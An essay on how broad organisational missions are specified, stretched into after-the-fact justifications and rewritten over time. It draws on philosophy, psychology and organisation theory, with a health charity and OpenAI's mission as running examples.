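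Dworkin was writing about the US Constitution, which forbids "cruel and unusual" punishments. The death penalty was common when the clause was adopted, but he thought this did not settle whether the penalty is cruel, because the framers had appealed to the concept of cruelty. He also thought that more detail would have turned such a clause from an appeal to a concept into a statement of someone's conception of it, without making the clause more precise.

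The trustees of the health charity can reconcile this with Richardson's method if they treat their specification as a theory of what relieving suffering requires, which they may have to correct. Depression can then count as suffering even though the founders didn't think of it. The current director can't win an argument by announcing what she has always meant by "suffering", because a junior nurse may have a better account of it. Similarly, OpenAI's executives could not settle what benefits humanity by reporting what they had in mind when they wrote the mission.

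Dworkin's distinction does not determine who should make the final decision. He acknowledged that there is a respectable case for judges deferring to other institutions, even when they think those institutions have misjudged people's rights. Staff who believe there is a best account of their organisation's purpose may likewise have to accept the board's account.

### Keeping to a specification

Suppose the trustees choose night-time care in January, and in March a donor offers to pay half the price of the scanner. If they respond by asking again what it means to relieve suffering, their January decision has had no effect.

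In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman explains how a settled plan narrows a person's options in a way that desires and beliefs alone do not. He imagines that he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He then has to work out how to get to the airport, so the relevant options are ways of getting there. His plan to meet a friend rules out the afternoon limousine, so he compares only the cab and the bus. Bratman says that prior intentions provide "a filter of admissibility" on options. Considerations such as price and speed matter only in choosing among the options that pass.

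The January plan raises questions for the trustees about how many nurses to hire and which patients to visit first. It also rules out any purchase that would use up the money for the nurses' wages. If paying half the price of the scanner would use up that money, the trustees can decline the donor's offer without comparing the merits of scanners and nurses.

A filter of this kind works only if people normally leave their plans alone. Bratman notes that plans would be of little use if we constantly reconsidered them, because we make them to save time and to coordinate with others. He also thinks that someone who discovers she cannot carry out her plan has to reconsider it. Other news, such as theatre tickets costing more than expected, gives her some reason to reconsider, but she may still do better to carry on. If moving the nurses to another district would save the charity £5,000, and reviewing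 the plan would cost £20,000 in staff time and cancelled visits, the trustees should keep the plan, even though they would change it if reviewing it cost nothing.

People rarely make this calculation, and Bratman thinks they mostly rely on habits about when to reconsider, which are reasonable if they work well enough in the long run. A charity could instead have a rule, such as reviewing its specification every three years, or earlier if it can no longer hire nurses.

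Bratman's case for stability rests on limited time and the need for coordination. He is not concerned with people who want to escape their own plans, and a large donation is the kind of news that makes reconsidering look worthwhile. Joseph Raz's notion of an "exclusionary reason", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is closer to this problem. In his example, Ann has to make an important investment decision after a long and stressful day, and her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on her own best assessment. Trustees who know they judge badly when offered a large donation could have a similar reason to ignore the offer until their next review.

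### How an interested person can use the same method

Suppose the director wants the scanner because it would make her reputation. She can specify "relieve suffering" as sparing patients the anxiety of a late diagnosis. She can also decide that duplicating the hospital's services is good because competition raises standards, that wealthy patients' fees will eventually help poorer ones, and that the night nurses were a response to one unusually hard winter. Her commitments now fit together as well as the trustees' did. Coherence is a property of the whole set, so she could achieve it by holding the purchase fixed and adjusting her other commitments to fit.

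Richardson's account allows her to do this. He holds that people may revise even their standard of coherence, so that the person deliberating "retains reflective sovereignty". That freedom lets a sincere trustee learn from a difficult case, but it also lets the director keep revising until the result favours the scanner.

A director may also lose the judgments that could have corrected her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, on Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments to fit each other, discusses proposals to leave out judgments that a person holds with little confidence. Critics reply that this can make the person's views more distorted. The entry considers someone with far-right commitments who still feels some attraction to equality and liberty. If that person discarded weakly held convictions, this attraction would presumably be among the first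 to be lost. A director who feels only slightly uneasy about neglecting the dying could lose her unease in the same way.

Richardson's defenders can point out that each adjustment has consequences elsewhere. If competing with the hospital is good for patients, the charity should be prepared to do it with maternity wards too, and the director probably doesn't want that. But this will stop her only if she cares about the inconsistency or someone else holds her accountable for it. Aristotle thought that people with bad motives misperceive what is good and can at most manage an imitation of practical wisdom, which he called "cleverness".

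Organisations face a further difficulty because they deliberate in groups. Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that group members have incentives to misrepresent their preferences when they disagree along ideological lines and want a particular outcome. A trustee who works at the private clinic might present herself as a champion of early diagnosis, and might even believe it, because people are good at finding reasons for what they want.

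It therefore matters who makes the purpose specific. Pinkard (2015), in *Henry Richardson's Presentation to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, reports that Richardson asked how people could make morality less indeterminate in a legitimate and authoritative way. In his later work, Richardson suggests that the moral community, roughly all persons, can ratify a conclusion that has already become widely and inclusively shared. A charity's trustees cannot claim that kind of approval for a plan they recently adopted, and a company that interprets the interests of all humanity on its own is even further from having it.

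### If there is no best account

Dworkin's argument depends on one conception of fairness being better than its rivals. W. B. Gallie's work on essentially contested concepts suggests that some words may have no single best conception. Gallie imagined a championship with no official scoring, in which each team has its own style and supporters who insist that it plays best. He thought disputes about art, democracy and social justice were similar. The parties use the same word, recognise some of the same examples and give serious arguments, but no general principle can settle their dispute.

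"Suffering" is probably less contested than "justice", with "benefit" somewhere in between. Even so, a physician who takes suffering to mean pain and a priest who takes it to mean despair could both be well informed and sincere, and still be guided by the charity's purpose to different decisions.

Gallie did not conclude that all uses of a contested word are equally good, and he thought that people who take their rivals seriously may improve their own arguments. Dworkin's benchmark cases also rule out some conceptions. Any account fails if it implies that a man with untreated bone cancer is not suffering. A reader of OpenAI's mission could likewise reject an interpretation that counted a famine as a benefit.

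These exclusions may not narrow a mission's meaning very much. Another essay in The New York Review of Books discusses Dworkin's principle that governments should treat everyone with equal concern. The economist Amartya Sen observed that almost any serious political philosophy can claim to satisfy it. A conservative who thinks government exists only to protect liberty can say he treats everyone equally, because everyone gets the same rights. Benchmark cases rule out the worst readings, but organisations are usually divided over readings that respectable people hold.

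### Reasons that other people can check

If an organisation has to state its reasons in public, other people can check whether it applies them consistently. Suppose the charity refuses to fund an arthritis clinic in the next county, explaining that it works only in its own. It later agrees to pay for the scanner, which would also be in the next county. The clinic's supporters can then ask what has changed. The trustees could admit a mistake, announce a new policy, or identify a relevant difference between the two requests. Critics can use whatever answer they give to judge later decisions.

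Requiring an organisation to interpret its purpose consistently can greatly limit the choices it can justify. Suppose a purpose has three admissible readings, each favouring a different option in every decision. Over five decisions, an organisation that may switch readings each time can justify 3⁵, or 243, combinations of choices. If it must use one reading throughout, it can justify only three.

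Real organisations can get around the need to be consistent. They can keep their reasons private, give reasons too general to conflict with anything, or draw finer distinctions. For example, they could exempt diagnostic equipment from the county limit. Inconsistency goes unchallenged unless someone compares the decisions and is in a position to complain. Consistency also doesn't stop a director whose preferred reading of the purpose always suits her, such as one who always favours equipment because it enhances her reputation.

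Two directors could therefore start from the same purpose, reason in the same way, and reach opposite conclusions about the scanner. The first wants it but turns it down after asking what relieving suffering requires. Her purpose has constrained her, although it doesn't mention scanners. The second has already decided to buy it and keeps specifying the purpose until it supports the purchase. Kant, Richardson and Dworkin show how a vague purpose can guide someone who wants to be guided by it, but their arguments give the second director no reason to stop doing this.

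## How does a broad goal become a justification after the fact?

The director has already decided to buy the scanner but still needs the trustees' approval, so she has to find a reason in the words "relieve suffering". A post hoc justification is a reason that someone finds after making or favouring a decision and then presents as if it had led to the decision. The director can do this without meaning to mislead anyone.

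The director of a charity that exists to relieve suffering sees a scanner at a conference and wants it. On the train home she asks herself how it fits the charity's purpose, and decides that it would help patients who suffer while they wait for a diagnosis. A nurse objects that people dying at home suffer more. The director reasonably asks the nurse for figures on unmet need, but she never asked the manufacturer for figures on anxiety. At the next meeting she tells the trustees that relieving suffering has always included the suffering of not knowing, and they approve the purchase. Two years later, a colleague who wants to fund genetic tests cites the scanner as proof that diagnosis is part of the charity's purpose.

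People do all of these things in honest deliberation too. The deliberation went wrong here because the director's wish came first and influenced where she looked and how hard. The wording of the purpose determined how much she could find. If the founders had written "pay for nurses to visit dying people at night", she would have found nothing in it to support a scanner.

### Why people need a respectable reason

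Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the research and concluded that people cannot simply believe whatever they like. They try to construct a justification that "would persuade a dispassionate observer", and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. To do this, they search their memories for supporting facts and rules, and may combine what they know into new theories. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones, then work out why a personality like hers suits academic life. She feels objective because she has reasons, and doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different reasons to mind and might even have let her justify the opposite conclusion.

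On Kunda's account, a purpose can restrain even a self-interested director. If the purpose is to relieve suffering, she probably can't convince herself that a villa in Spain serves it, so she won't sincerely propose one. A broad purpose restrains her less because its wording allows more respectable arguments.

Psychologists have not settled which wishes affect reasoning in this way. Kunda counted any wish about the outcome. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, consider the narrower view that a wish matters to the extent that the conclusion bears on a person's identity. They find this plausible, but also cite evidence of bias in abstract tasks with nothing personal at stake. If identity matters most, believing in a mission may do little to protect people from this bias. For example, an employee who turned down a better salary to work for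 a charity has a strong personal reason to think that its decisions serve its purpose.

### Elastic reasons

Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, distinguished factors that people think they should consider from factors they want to consider but know they should not. He proposed that the second kind influence a judgment more when the legitimate factors are "elastic", or imprecise. In a 1995 paper, he made a similar claim about choices between a tempting option and a better one.

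Invented figures for the scanner show why this could happen. The trustees have agreed to fund whichever project gives patients more days of relief. If the nurses would provide 900 days and the scanner 700, the director has to give up the scanner. But if honest estimates run from 600 to 1,000 days for the nurses and from 500 to 950 for the scanner, she can quote 700 for the nurses and 900 for the scanner, both within range. She can defend the scanner whenever the top of its range is above the bottom of the nurses' range. A goal that is testable in March and Simon's sense keeps the ranges narrow. Under a broad mission they are wider, because people have to decide what counts as relief as well as estimate how much each project would provide.

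In a small experiment in 1979, Melvin Snyder and colleagues asked students to watch a film on one of two televisions. A stranger was already sitting in front of each, and one wore a leg brace. When both televisions showed the same film, 58 per cent of the students sat beside the person with the brace. When the films were different, only 17 per cent did. The researchers varied which film played on which television, so a preference for either film cannot explain the drop. Presumably many students wanted to avoid the disabled stranger but did not want to see themselves as people who would. The choice of films gave them another reason to sit elsewhere.

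### Redefining merit to fit the candidate

Hiring is a closer parallel to a mission, because most people accept the goal of choosing "the best person for the job" without fully defining it. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, ran six studies of hiring and college admissions. In one, men chose between two candidates for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. About three-quarters chose the better-educated candidate when that candidate was a man or when they did not know the candidates' sex, but fewer than half did when that candidate was a woman. Participants justified such choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Norton and colleagues argue that this let participants appear unbiased to themselves and to others.

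Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied the shifting criteria more directly in "Constructed Criteria" (2005). Their participants assessed an applicant for the job of police chief, who was a man for some participants and a woman for others. Some read about an applicant with experience on the streets but little education, and others about one with the opposite strengths. Participants gave men and women with the same file similar ratings for toughness, education and so on. But they rated a credential as more important to the job when a male applicant had it, and did not do the same for women. In a second study, about a professorship in women's studies, participants shifted the criteria in favour of the female applicant instead.

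In a third study, Uhlmann and Cohen asked some participants to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex. These participants did not discriminate. This is the most important result for the question of missions because it suggests that being free to choose the criteria afterwards helped cause the discrimination and was not just an excuse for it.

The experiments used small samples, and the main result has not held up well. When a team that included Uhlmann ran a much larger study in 2020, using materials from the 2005 paper and a later one, male evaluators favoured the female applicants. Participants who considered themselves especially objective tended to choose criteria that suited the women, the reverse of the original finding. Participants who had taken part in similar studies before were also more likely to favour women, so some may have been trying not to look sexist.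 The replication undermines the claim about discrimination against women but is still consistent with the idea that people fit criteria to the candidate they favour, though it supports that idea less strongly than a successful repeat would have. The team did not repeat the study in which participants committed to criteria in advance.

### Harder questions for the other side

The director also examined the nurse's objection more closely than her own proposal. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this difference as people asking whether they *can* believe something they like, but whether they *must* believe something they dislike. People can believe almost any claim about a broad purpose but must believe hardly any of them.

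In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper for a made-up enzyme condition. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed this was good news, and others believed it meant they were at risk of illness. The students who thought the result was bad waited longer before accepting it, and about half of them tested themselves again, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. Repeating a test is sensible, but both groups had the same evidence, so the bias was in repeating it more often when the result was unwelcome.

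People may also give the same reason more weight when they are tempted. *Temptation-Based Reasoning* predicts that the more attractive an indulgence is, the more generously someone will interpret a given excuse for it. A director who wants a scanner may find "early diagnosis relieves anxiety" a convincing reason to buy one, but might have found the same reason weak if someone had proposed a leaflet.

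It is hard to show that wishes cause this pattern, because people's existing beliefs usually favour the same conclusion as their wishes. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave studies on capital punishment to students who supported it and students who opposed it. Each group thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted. The students may have wanted to be right, or they may have doubted a surprising result, as a careful scientist might.

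In 2011, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross tried to separate the effects of wishes and prior beliefs on how people judge evidence. They found people who believed that care at home was better for children but planned to use day care, so their beliefs and wishes conflicted. These participants read about two studies with opposite results, one that had assigned children to groups at random and one that had matched them statistically. They preferred whichever method made day care look harmless, so their wishes seemed to outweigh their beliefs.

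Charles Ebersole ran a much larger version in 2019, with parents as well as people who expected to become parents. A later analysis of his data found the reverse. Participants favoured the method that supported what they already believed, and their hopes made no detectable difference. Before some participants learned the results, Ebersole asked them to say which method they trusted, and this removed the bias towards their beliefs.

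If this result is right, a critic who looks only for selfish motives will miss some cases. The AI executive who wants the exclusive contract may gain nothing from it. She may have believed for years that humanity is safer if her company leads, and so read that belief into the mission. Ebersole's findings suggest that choosing the criteria in advance would help in her case too.

Kunda describes work by Philip Tetlock in which people judging a simulated murder trial relied less on the evidence they heard first if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their views to others. Telling them after they had heard the evidence made no difference. A hearing in front of the trustees will therefore do more good if the director knows about it before she visits the conference. It won't always help, though. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their judgments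 gave more weight to irrelevant information.

### "What we always meant"

The director's claim that the purpose had always included diagnosis may be an honest mistake. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on busing children to racially integrated schools. They later put the students into discussion groups with someone who had prepared strong arguments for the opposite side. Many students changed their minds and, when asked to recall their original answers, remembered views close to their new ones.

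The new view may not last. In two other experiments, people choosing between options with several features came to value the features of the option they were about to choose. When they repeated the task six to eight weeks later, their preferences had returned almost to where they began, and then shifted again to support whichever option they chose the second time.

Left to herself, the director might therefore forget by the summer that she had thought so highly of early diagnosis. But her staff have recorded the new reading in the minutes and the annual report, where her colleague with the genetic tests can find it. He never wanted the scanner, and may sincerely believe that he is following the charity's purpose. An organisation's files can thus accumulate justifications that one person would have forgotten. After several such decisions, even a sincere newcomer may be unable to tell from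 the record what the purpose excludes.

### Solutions looking for problems

An organisation can make a decision first and supply the reason later, even if nobody reasons badly. For example, a scanner manufacturer may have been visiting charities for months, while one charity's fundraiser has a donor who wants his name on something and its trustees have nothing on the agenda for their June meeting. If these circumstances happen to coincide, the charity buys a scanner, and someone then has to write down which problem it solves.

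Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described decisions of this kind in "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" (1972). They studied what they called organised anarchies, where goals are unclear, people don't fully understand how the organisation works, and participants come and go. Universities were their main example. They argued that in such places problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arrive more or less independently. Each occasion is like a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The decision depends heavily on what is in the bin and which other bins are available.

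The model allows for three ways of making a choice. In "resolution", people work on the attached problems until they solve them. In "oversight", they choose quickly, before any problem becomes attached. In "flight", the problems move to another occasion, so people can finally choose but solve nothing. In computer simulations that varied the workload and the rules about who could take part in what, resolution was usually not the most common. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts objected in 2001 that the simulations do not represent the verbal theory. The simulations are therefore weak evidence, but the verbal theory still describes a recognisable kind of meeting.

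The model includes rules about which problems people may bring to which meeting, and a mission could limit proposals in a similar way. The chair of a charity that exists to run night nursing can rule out a proposal for a scanner. If the charity's mission is instead to relieve suffering, people can propose nearly any solution at nearly any meeting, and timing will have more influence on which ones are approved.

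The organisation theorist Karl Weick put even more emphasis on hindsight. He thought people in organisations mostly understand what they are doing by looking back at it. He liked to quote the line "How can I know what I think until I see what I say?" One of his examples came from Harold Garfinkel's study of jurors. Jurors are supposed to establish the facts and then reach a verdict, but Garfinkel found that they often worked out what made their decision correct only after they had made it. A mission statement gives an organisation's members words for explaining their decisions in this way. If an annual report has a chapter for each part of the mission, it may be a more accurate record of how staff grouped the year's projects in December than of why anyone started them.

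### Words and actions that do not match

The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that many organisations give justifications that don't fit their decisions. They depend on groups whose demands conflict, so no single action can satisfy all of them. But an organisation can meet one demand in what its leaders say, another in what they formally decide and a third in what its staff do.

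The health charity could face this problem if its volunteers care about the dying and its largest donor cares about technology. The director might devote her speeches to the dying, have the trustees adopt a plan for more night nursing, and spend the money on the scanner. She wouldn't have to claim that the scanner serves dying patients. In his later work, Brunsson added that talking about one aim can make it easier to act against it, because the people who care about that aim feel the organisation has listened to them. On this view, an organisation might praise its mission most when it is about to depart from it.

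Brunsson did not think this was always bad. An organisation whose words had to match its actions might adopt lower ideals, since those are easier to match. But his theory makes evidence about missions harder to interpret. If a company often repeats its mission, it may be guided by the mission, using it to justify what it does, or making up in words for what it does not do.

### Why the argument is not evidence

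A board member who receives a well-written case for a decision wants to know how much it should change her mind. Yudkowsky's "The Bottom Line" (2007) addresses this with an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs suggest which box it is in, but none is conclusive. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who first writes his conclusion, that box B contains the diamond, at the bottom of a sheet of paper. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. Another person lists all the signs she can find, works out what they imply and writes her conclusion last.

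The two sheets might look identical, but the arguer's conclusion depends only on who hired him. He would have written the same last line if the diamond had been in box A, so the arguments he adds above it don't make it more likely to be true. Yudkowsky thought the same applies when people argue with themselves. A driver who can't face paying for new brakes can collect reasons to think the squealing is harmless, but those reasons don't make a crash less likely.

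When a mission is broad, a convincing argument that a decision serves it can be weak evidence that it does, as an example with invented numbers shows. The AI executive asks an assistant for a memo showing that the exclusive contract serves the mission. Before reading it, a board member thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the contract does. The mission is so broad that the assistant could write a convincing memo for 95 out of 100 contracts that serve it and for 90 out of 100 that do not. After reading a convincing memo, the board member should put the chance at 95/(95 + 90), or about 51 per cent, which is barely higher than her first estimate.

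If the mission were narrow enough that the assistant could write a convincing memo for only 30 out of 100 bad contracts, the same calculation would give a 95/(95 + 30), or 76 per cent, chance that the contract was good. The assistant would be just as biased as before, but a convincing memo from her would now be useful evidence. Even with the broad mission, approval from an independent analyst who approved 80 per cent of good contracts and 20 per cent of bad ones would bring the chance to 80 per cent. If the assistant couldn't make a case under the broad mission, the chance would fall to 5/(5 + 10), or one in three.

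Judging an argument by where it came from is unfair when a reader can check the argument completely, since a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. If the memo includes a signed promise to spend the revenue on safety research, the board can read the promise and give it some weight. But a board member judging a claim about what benefits humanity can't list everything the assistant left out, so she has to rely on the assistant's selection, and the assistant made that selection with the conclusion already in mind.

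### Finding out what one wants by acting

March thought people were too quick to condemn acting first and finding reasons later. In "The Technology of Foolishness" (1971), he complained that theories of rational choice treat goals as given before anyone acts. Parents, however, encourage children to try things they don't yet like, because children develop their tastes by doing so. March saw no reason to think adults or organisations had finished developing theirs.

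March suggested that people should sometimes treat their goals as hypotheses and test them by acting in ways they can't yet justify. He even defended some hypocrisy, because someone whose conduct doesn't match his good intentions may be trying out a better way of living, and attacking him for the mismatch could end the attempt. March meant this playfulness to be a temporary break from the usual rules, after which people should return to asking what makes sense.

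The health charity's trustees may have discovered their reason for funding night nurses only after they had decided to do it. Perhaps they first paid for the nurses only because a grant had to be spent by March and nurses were available. After that winter, they realised that they most valued having someone there at an hour when nobody else would come. That reason could then guide their later choices.

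Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, offered a different defence in "Rationalization Is Rational" (2020). He accepts that people often act first and then invent the beliefs and desires that would have made their action rational. But he points out that actions also come from habits, instincts and social norms, which evolution, experience and culture have shaped. These habits, instincts and norms may contain useful information that a person has never put into words. By inventing a reason for her action and then adopting it, she can make some of that information available for reasoning. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. For example, an experienced nurse who always sits down before she talks to a family may say she does it so they won't feel rushed. That may not be how she got the habit, but it is a good aim to teach new nurses.

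Weick told a story about soldiers lost in the Alps who found their way back to camp with a map that turned out to show the Pyrenees. He got it from a poem by Miroslav Holub, so it may never have happened. He took it to show that a wrong account of a situation can still help if it gets people moving. But the soldiers could compare the map with the mountains as they walked, and the trustees who paid for night nurses could see how the families responded. A company with a mistaken view of what will benefit humanity over the next century may not discover its mistake in time to correct it.

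Cushman's argument depends on where the decision came from. Years of contact with patients formed the nurse's habit, so the reason she invents for it may contain some truth about patients. If the charity bought its scanner because a salesman was persuasive, trustees who work out a rationale for the purchase will mostly learn what persuades them. The executive's contract may similarly reflect a need for cash. If so, the reading of the mission she derives from it will tend to favour whatever brings in cash.

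March and Cushman best explain decisions in organisations that do not yet know what they want, where nobody gains much from a particular answer and the results soon become visible. Yudkowsky's argument applies when someone offers the reason as evidence that the decision was right, especially to people who have to approve it. Both accounts can be correct about the same purchase. The director's theory of early diagnosis gives the trustees no reason to think that buying the scanner served their purpose, but it might still be a good proposal for next year's work. To use the theory as March suggests, she would have to present it as a new idea that the charity could try and might reject. Instead, she tells the trustees that "relieve suffering" had always meant this, which gives them nothing to test.

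## Why do organisations rewrite their missions, and when is the rewriting merely convenient?

The director of the health charity could tell her trustees that "relieve suffering" had always covered diagnosis. If the charity's mission had been to pay for night nurses, nobody would have believed her, and she would have had to ask them to change it. Organisations with narrow missions often have to rewrite them before doing something new, while those with broad missions can keep the wording and reinterpret it. A rewrite at least leaves a record of both wordings. But organisations revise their missions for many reasons, some of which would persuade a board that had no particular decision to justify.

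### Reaching the goal

President Franklin Roosevelt, who could not walk unaided after catching polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938. Baghdady and Maddock's *Marching to a Different Mission* quotes its mission as "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against the disease. The foundation collected small gifts through a campaign called the March of Dimes, built up about 3,100 chapters run almost entirely by volunteers, and supported the research that led to Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the US government licensed in April 1955. The foundation is now itself called the March of Dimes, and its history says that new polio cases then fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful.

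In July 1958 the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, announced that it would take on birth defects and juvenile arthritis while continuing its remaining work on polio. It could have closed instead, or taken its campaign to countries that still had polio.

The sociologist David Sills had discussed this kind of change a year earlier in *The Volunteers* (1957). He called it the succession of goals, in which an organisation that has reached its goal, or can no longer reach it, adopts another. Sills studied the foundation's local chapters and found that many volunteers had joined for reasons that had little to do with polio, such as a wish to serve their community, so they could move to another cause. *Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025), a history based on the foundation's archives, reports that the foundation's leaders had commissioned Sills's research, so he was studying an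 organisation that was already planning its next step.

Goal succession, in which an organisation replaces a goal it has largely achieved with a new one, can be sensible. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis had spent years building a national network of volunteers, and closing it as soon as polio receded would have wasted that work. But its staff would also have lost their jobs, and its leaders their positions. The chapters fit the garbage can model of decision-making, in which organisations can have a solution before they have found a problem to apply it to.

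### Staying in business

An organisation can also lose sight of its goal long before reaching it. Robert Michels described this in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing mainly on the history of the German Social Democrats. The party set out to replace capitalism and built a large membership, newspapers, a treasury and a paid staff for that purpose. Michels argued that officials who depended on the party for a living became unwilling to risk it in a confrontation with the state, so preserving the organisation became an end in itself. The party didn't need to delete revolution from its programme, because its leaders could always say that the time was not yet right.

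Robert Merton found a similar process in government offices. In a 1940 essay, "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", he argued that officials who learn to follow rules strictly can come to treat the rules as the aim. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen US citizenship because Byrd's expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence. The residence rule presumably existed to ensure that new citizens had a real connection with the United States, and Balchen had left the country to serve on an American expedition.

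Michels and Merton both describe goal displacement, which can go on for decades without any change to the wording of a mission. The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) eventually changed its wording too. It began in London in 1844 with the aim of improving the spiritual condition of young men in the drapery and other trades. A century later, American YMCAs were running gymnasiums, swimming pools and evening classes, and many of their users were not young, male or Protestant.

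Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton explained the change in "From Evangelism to General Service" (1963). Local YMCAs got much of their income from members and users, so they had to offer what those people would pay for. Each branch could make its own decisions, and its lay board was largely free of clergy control. The staff had no strong professional doctrine to defend. The YMCA's aim of developing Christian character was also broad enough that a branch could plausibly describe a swimming pool as serving it. Zald and Denton largely regarded the change as successful adaptation. An evangelist from 1844 might have called it surrender, though it happened so gradually that he would have struggled to date it.

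Donors can push an organisation in the same way. In a 1966 study of charities for the blind, the sociologist Robert Scott found that programmes had come to concentrate on blind people who could work, because this group appealed more to donors, although most blind people at the time were elderly. A charity that made this change could still say that it helped the blind.

### Winning allies

An organisation may also gain other people's support by letting them decide what its purpose means. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Private power companies fought it, and it needed support in the valley. Its leaders promised to work at the "grass roots", meaning through local institutions and with local people involved in decisions.

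Philip Selznick, a sociologist who did fieldwork at the TVA during the Second World War, argued in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) that this doctrine left open the important questions of which institutions and which people it meant. The TVA handed much of its agricultural programme to the state agricultural colleges and their advisers. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly represented better-off farmers. Selznick called phrases such as "grass roots" "unanalyzed abstractions", and thought that whoever was in a position to define them would do so to suit themselves.

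The colleges and their allies then influenced the TVA well beyond farming. By Selznick's account, the TVA's agricultural staff took the colleges' side against other federal agencies, including one that helped tenants and poor farmers. The staff also helped reverse an early policy of keeping a wide strip of land around the reservoirs in public ownership. Selznick called the process "cooptation", which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to ward off a threat. The TVA gained political protection by giving the colleges and their allies a say in what it did.

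Similar bargains take place inside organisations. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition whose members mostly agree on highly ambiguous goals but disagree about the more definite ones underneath. Members can tolerate this disagreement because they seldom have to settle everything at once. A firm may satisfy its sales staff this month and its production staff next month without ever deciding which group matters more.

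A merger can give organisations an honest reason to broaden a mission. Suppose a charity that pays for night nurses merges with one that runs a day centre for people with dementia. Neither group of trustees would accept the other's purpose, so they agree on "care for people in this county who need it". They didn't choose the new wording to justify a decision. But it allows many things that both old purposes excluded, and a later director may take advantage of that.

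Eric Eisenberg, a scholar of communication, defended ambiguous wording in "Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication" (1984), when most writers assumed that clearer communication was better. He argued that ambiguity lets people with different views support the same statement and act together, an effect he called "unified diversity". It also helps an organisation change course without appearing to break with its past. Eisenberg noted that it also lets speakers deny having meant whatever turns out to be unwelcome. A board may gain this deniability even if it chose the wording only to unite people.

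### What predicts a new mission?

These accounts come mostly from studies of single organisations, chosen because something interesting had happened to them. Two studies followed larger groups of nonprofits over time.

Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014), in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, used interviews with the heads of 155 nonprofits in Minneapolis and St Paul between 1980 and the mid-1990s. They recorded which of nine activities, such as housing or recreation, and which of thirteen groups of beneficiaries each mission statement mentioned. They also asked which other nonprofits in the study each organisation exchanged information, staff or clients with, and at which ones its managers knew someone personally. They then tested what predicted a mission's content four years later, controlling for its earlier content.

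Nonprofits that depended heavily on donations or government funding were no more likely than others to change their missions. The missions of the nonprofits they had ties with did predict changes. If the share of a nonprofit's ties that were with nonprofits whose missions included a given activity was ten percentage points higher, the odds that its own mission would include that activity four years later were about 29 per cent higher. Its own earlier mission was a far stronger predictor, with odds roughly 160 times higher if the activity was already included.

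Koch and colleagues could not tell why missions converged. Managers may learn from their contacts about unmet needs or new grants, or come to value the same things after working together. The effect was no stronger among organisations uncertain about their income, which counts against the idea that they copied others out of anxiety. The study also covered only organisations that survived.

*Taking Nonprofits at Their Word* (Berlan, 2013) followed 152 internationally active American nonprofits from 1997 to 2010. Berlan compared the short description of purpose on each organisation's annual tax form with the one from the year before. He found 266 changes of wording and judged 131 of them substantive because they altered the range of activities that the purpose allowed. On average, that is less than one substantive change per organisation in fourteen years.

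Government funding made no detectable difference here either. Organisations that spent a larger share of their budget on a single programme made fewer substantive changes, and those with a formal membership changed their wording less often, perhaps because members would have objected. The clearest result was for 2008, when the odds of a change in wording were about four and a half times those in 1998. Berlan attributes this mainly to the tax authorities' redesign of their form, and many organisations apparently rewrote their purpose because they had a new box to fill in. The financial crisis is a less likely explanation because the effect did not last into 2009 and 2010.

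Funders do have influence. Koch and colleagues cite a 1998 survey in which nearly a quarter of respondents admitted changing priorities or goals to get a particular contribution. A charity can do that without changing its mission statement, or can change the statement and then change it back within the four years between interviews. Berlan begins with a nonprofit that replaced scattered one-off projects with a permanent presence in particular communities but kept the same mission statement. His case studies suggest that groups inside a nonprofit form around rival interpretations of its mission, and that one group's interpretation dominates until another's replaces it.

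Both studies show that wholesale revision is uncommon and that money is a poor predictor of it. Neither recorded whether an organisation had already made a decision that the new wording then justified, so they cannot show how many revisions were convenient.

### Drift or adaptation

People call a change of mission "mission drift" if they dislike it and adaptation if they like it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drifting effectively* (2019) summarises a theory by Matthew Grimes, Trenton Williams and Eric Yanfei Zhao about when audiences see one or the other. An organisation risks looking inauthentic if it departs from its stated mission, and unresponsive if it sticks to that mission while the world changes. Its leaders can influence how audiences judge it through what the three researchers call "mission work", such as presenting a new activity as building on what the organisation already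 was. For example, Google set out to organise the world's information, and when it moved into robotics and biotechnology, it coordinated the moves in a way that made them look like deliberate additions to that identity.

This theory explains how audiences react to a new mission, but not whether they are right. A company that bought a robotics firm on a whim could rewrite its mission in the same way as one that had planned the purchase for years, so public acceptance of the new mission is poor evidence that the organisation revised it in good faith.

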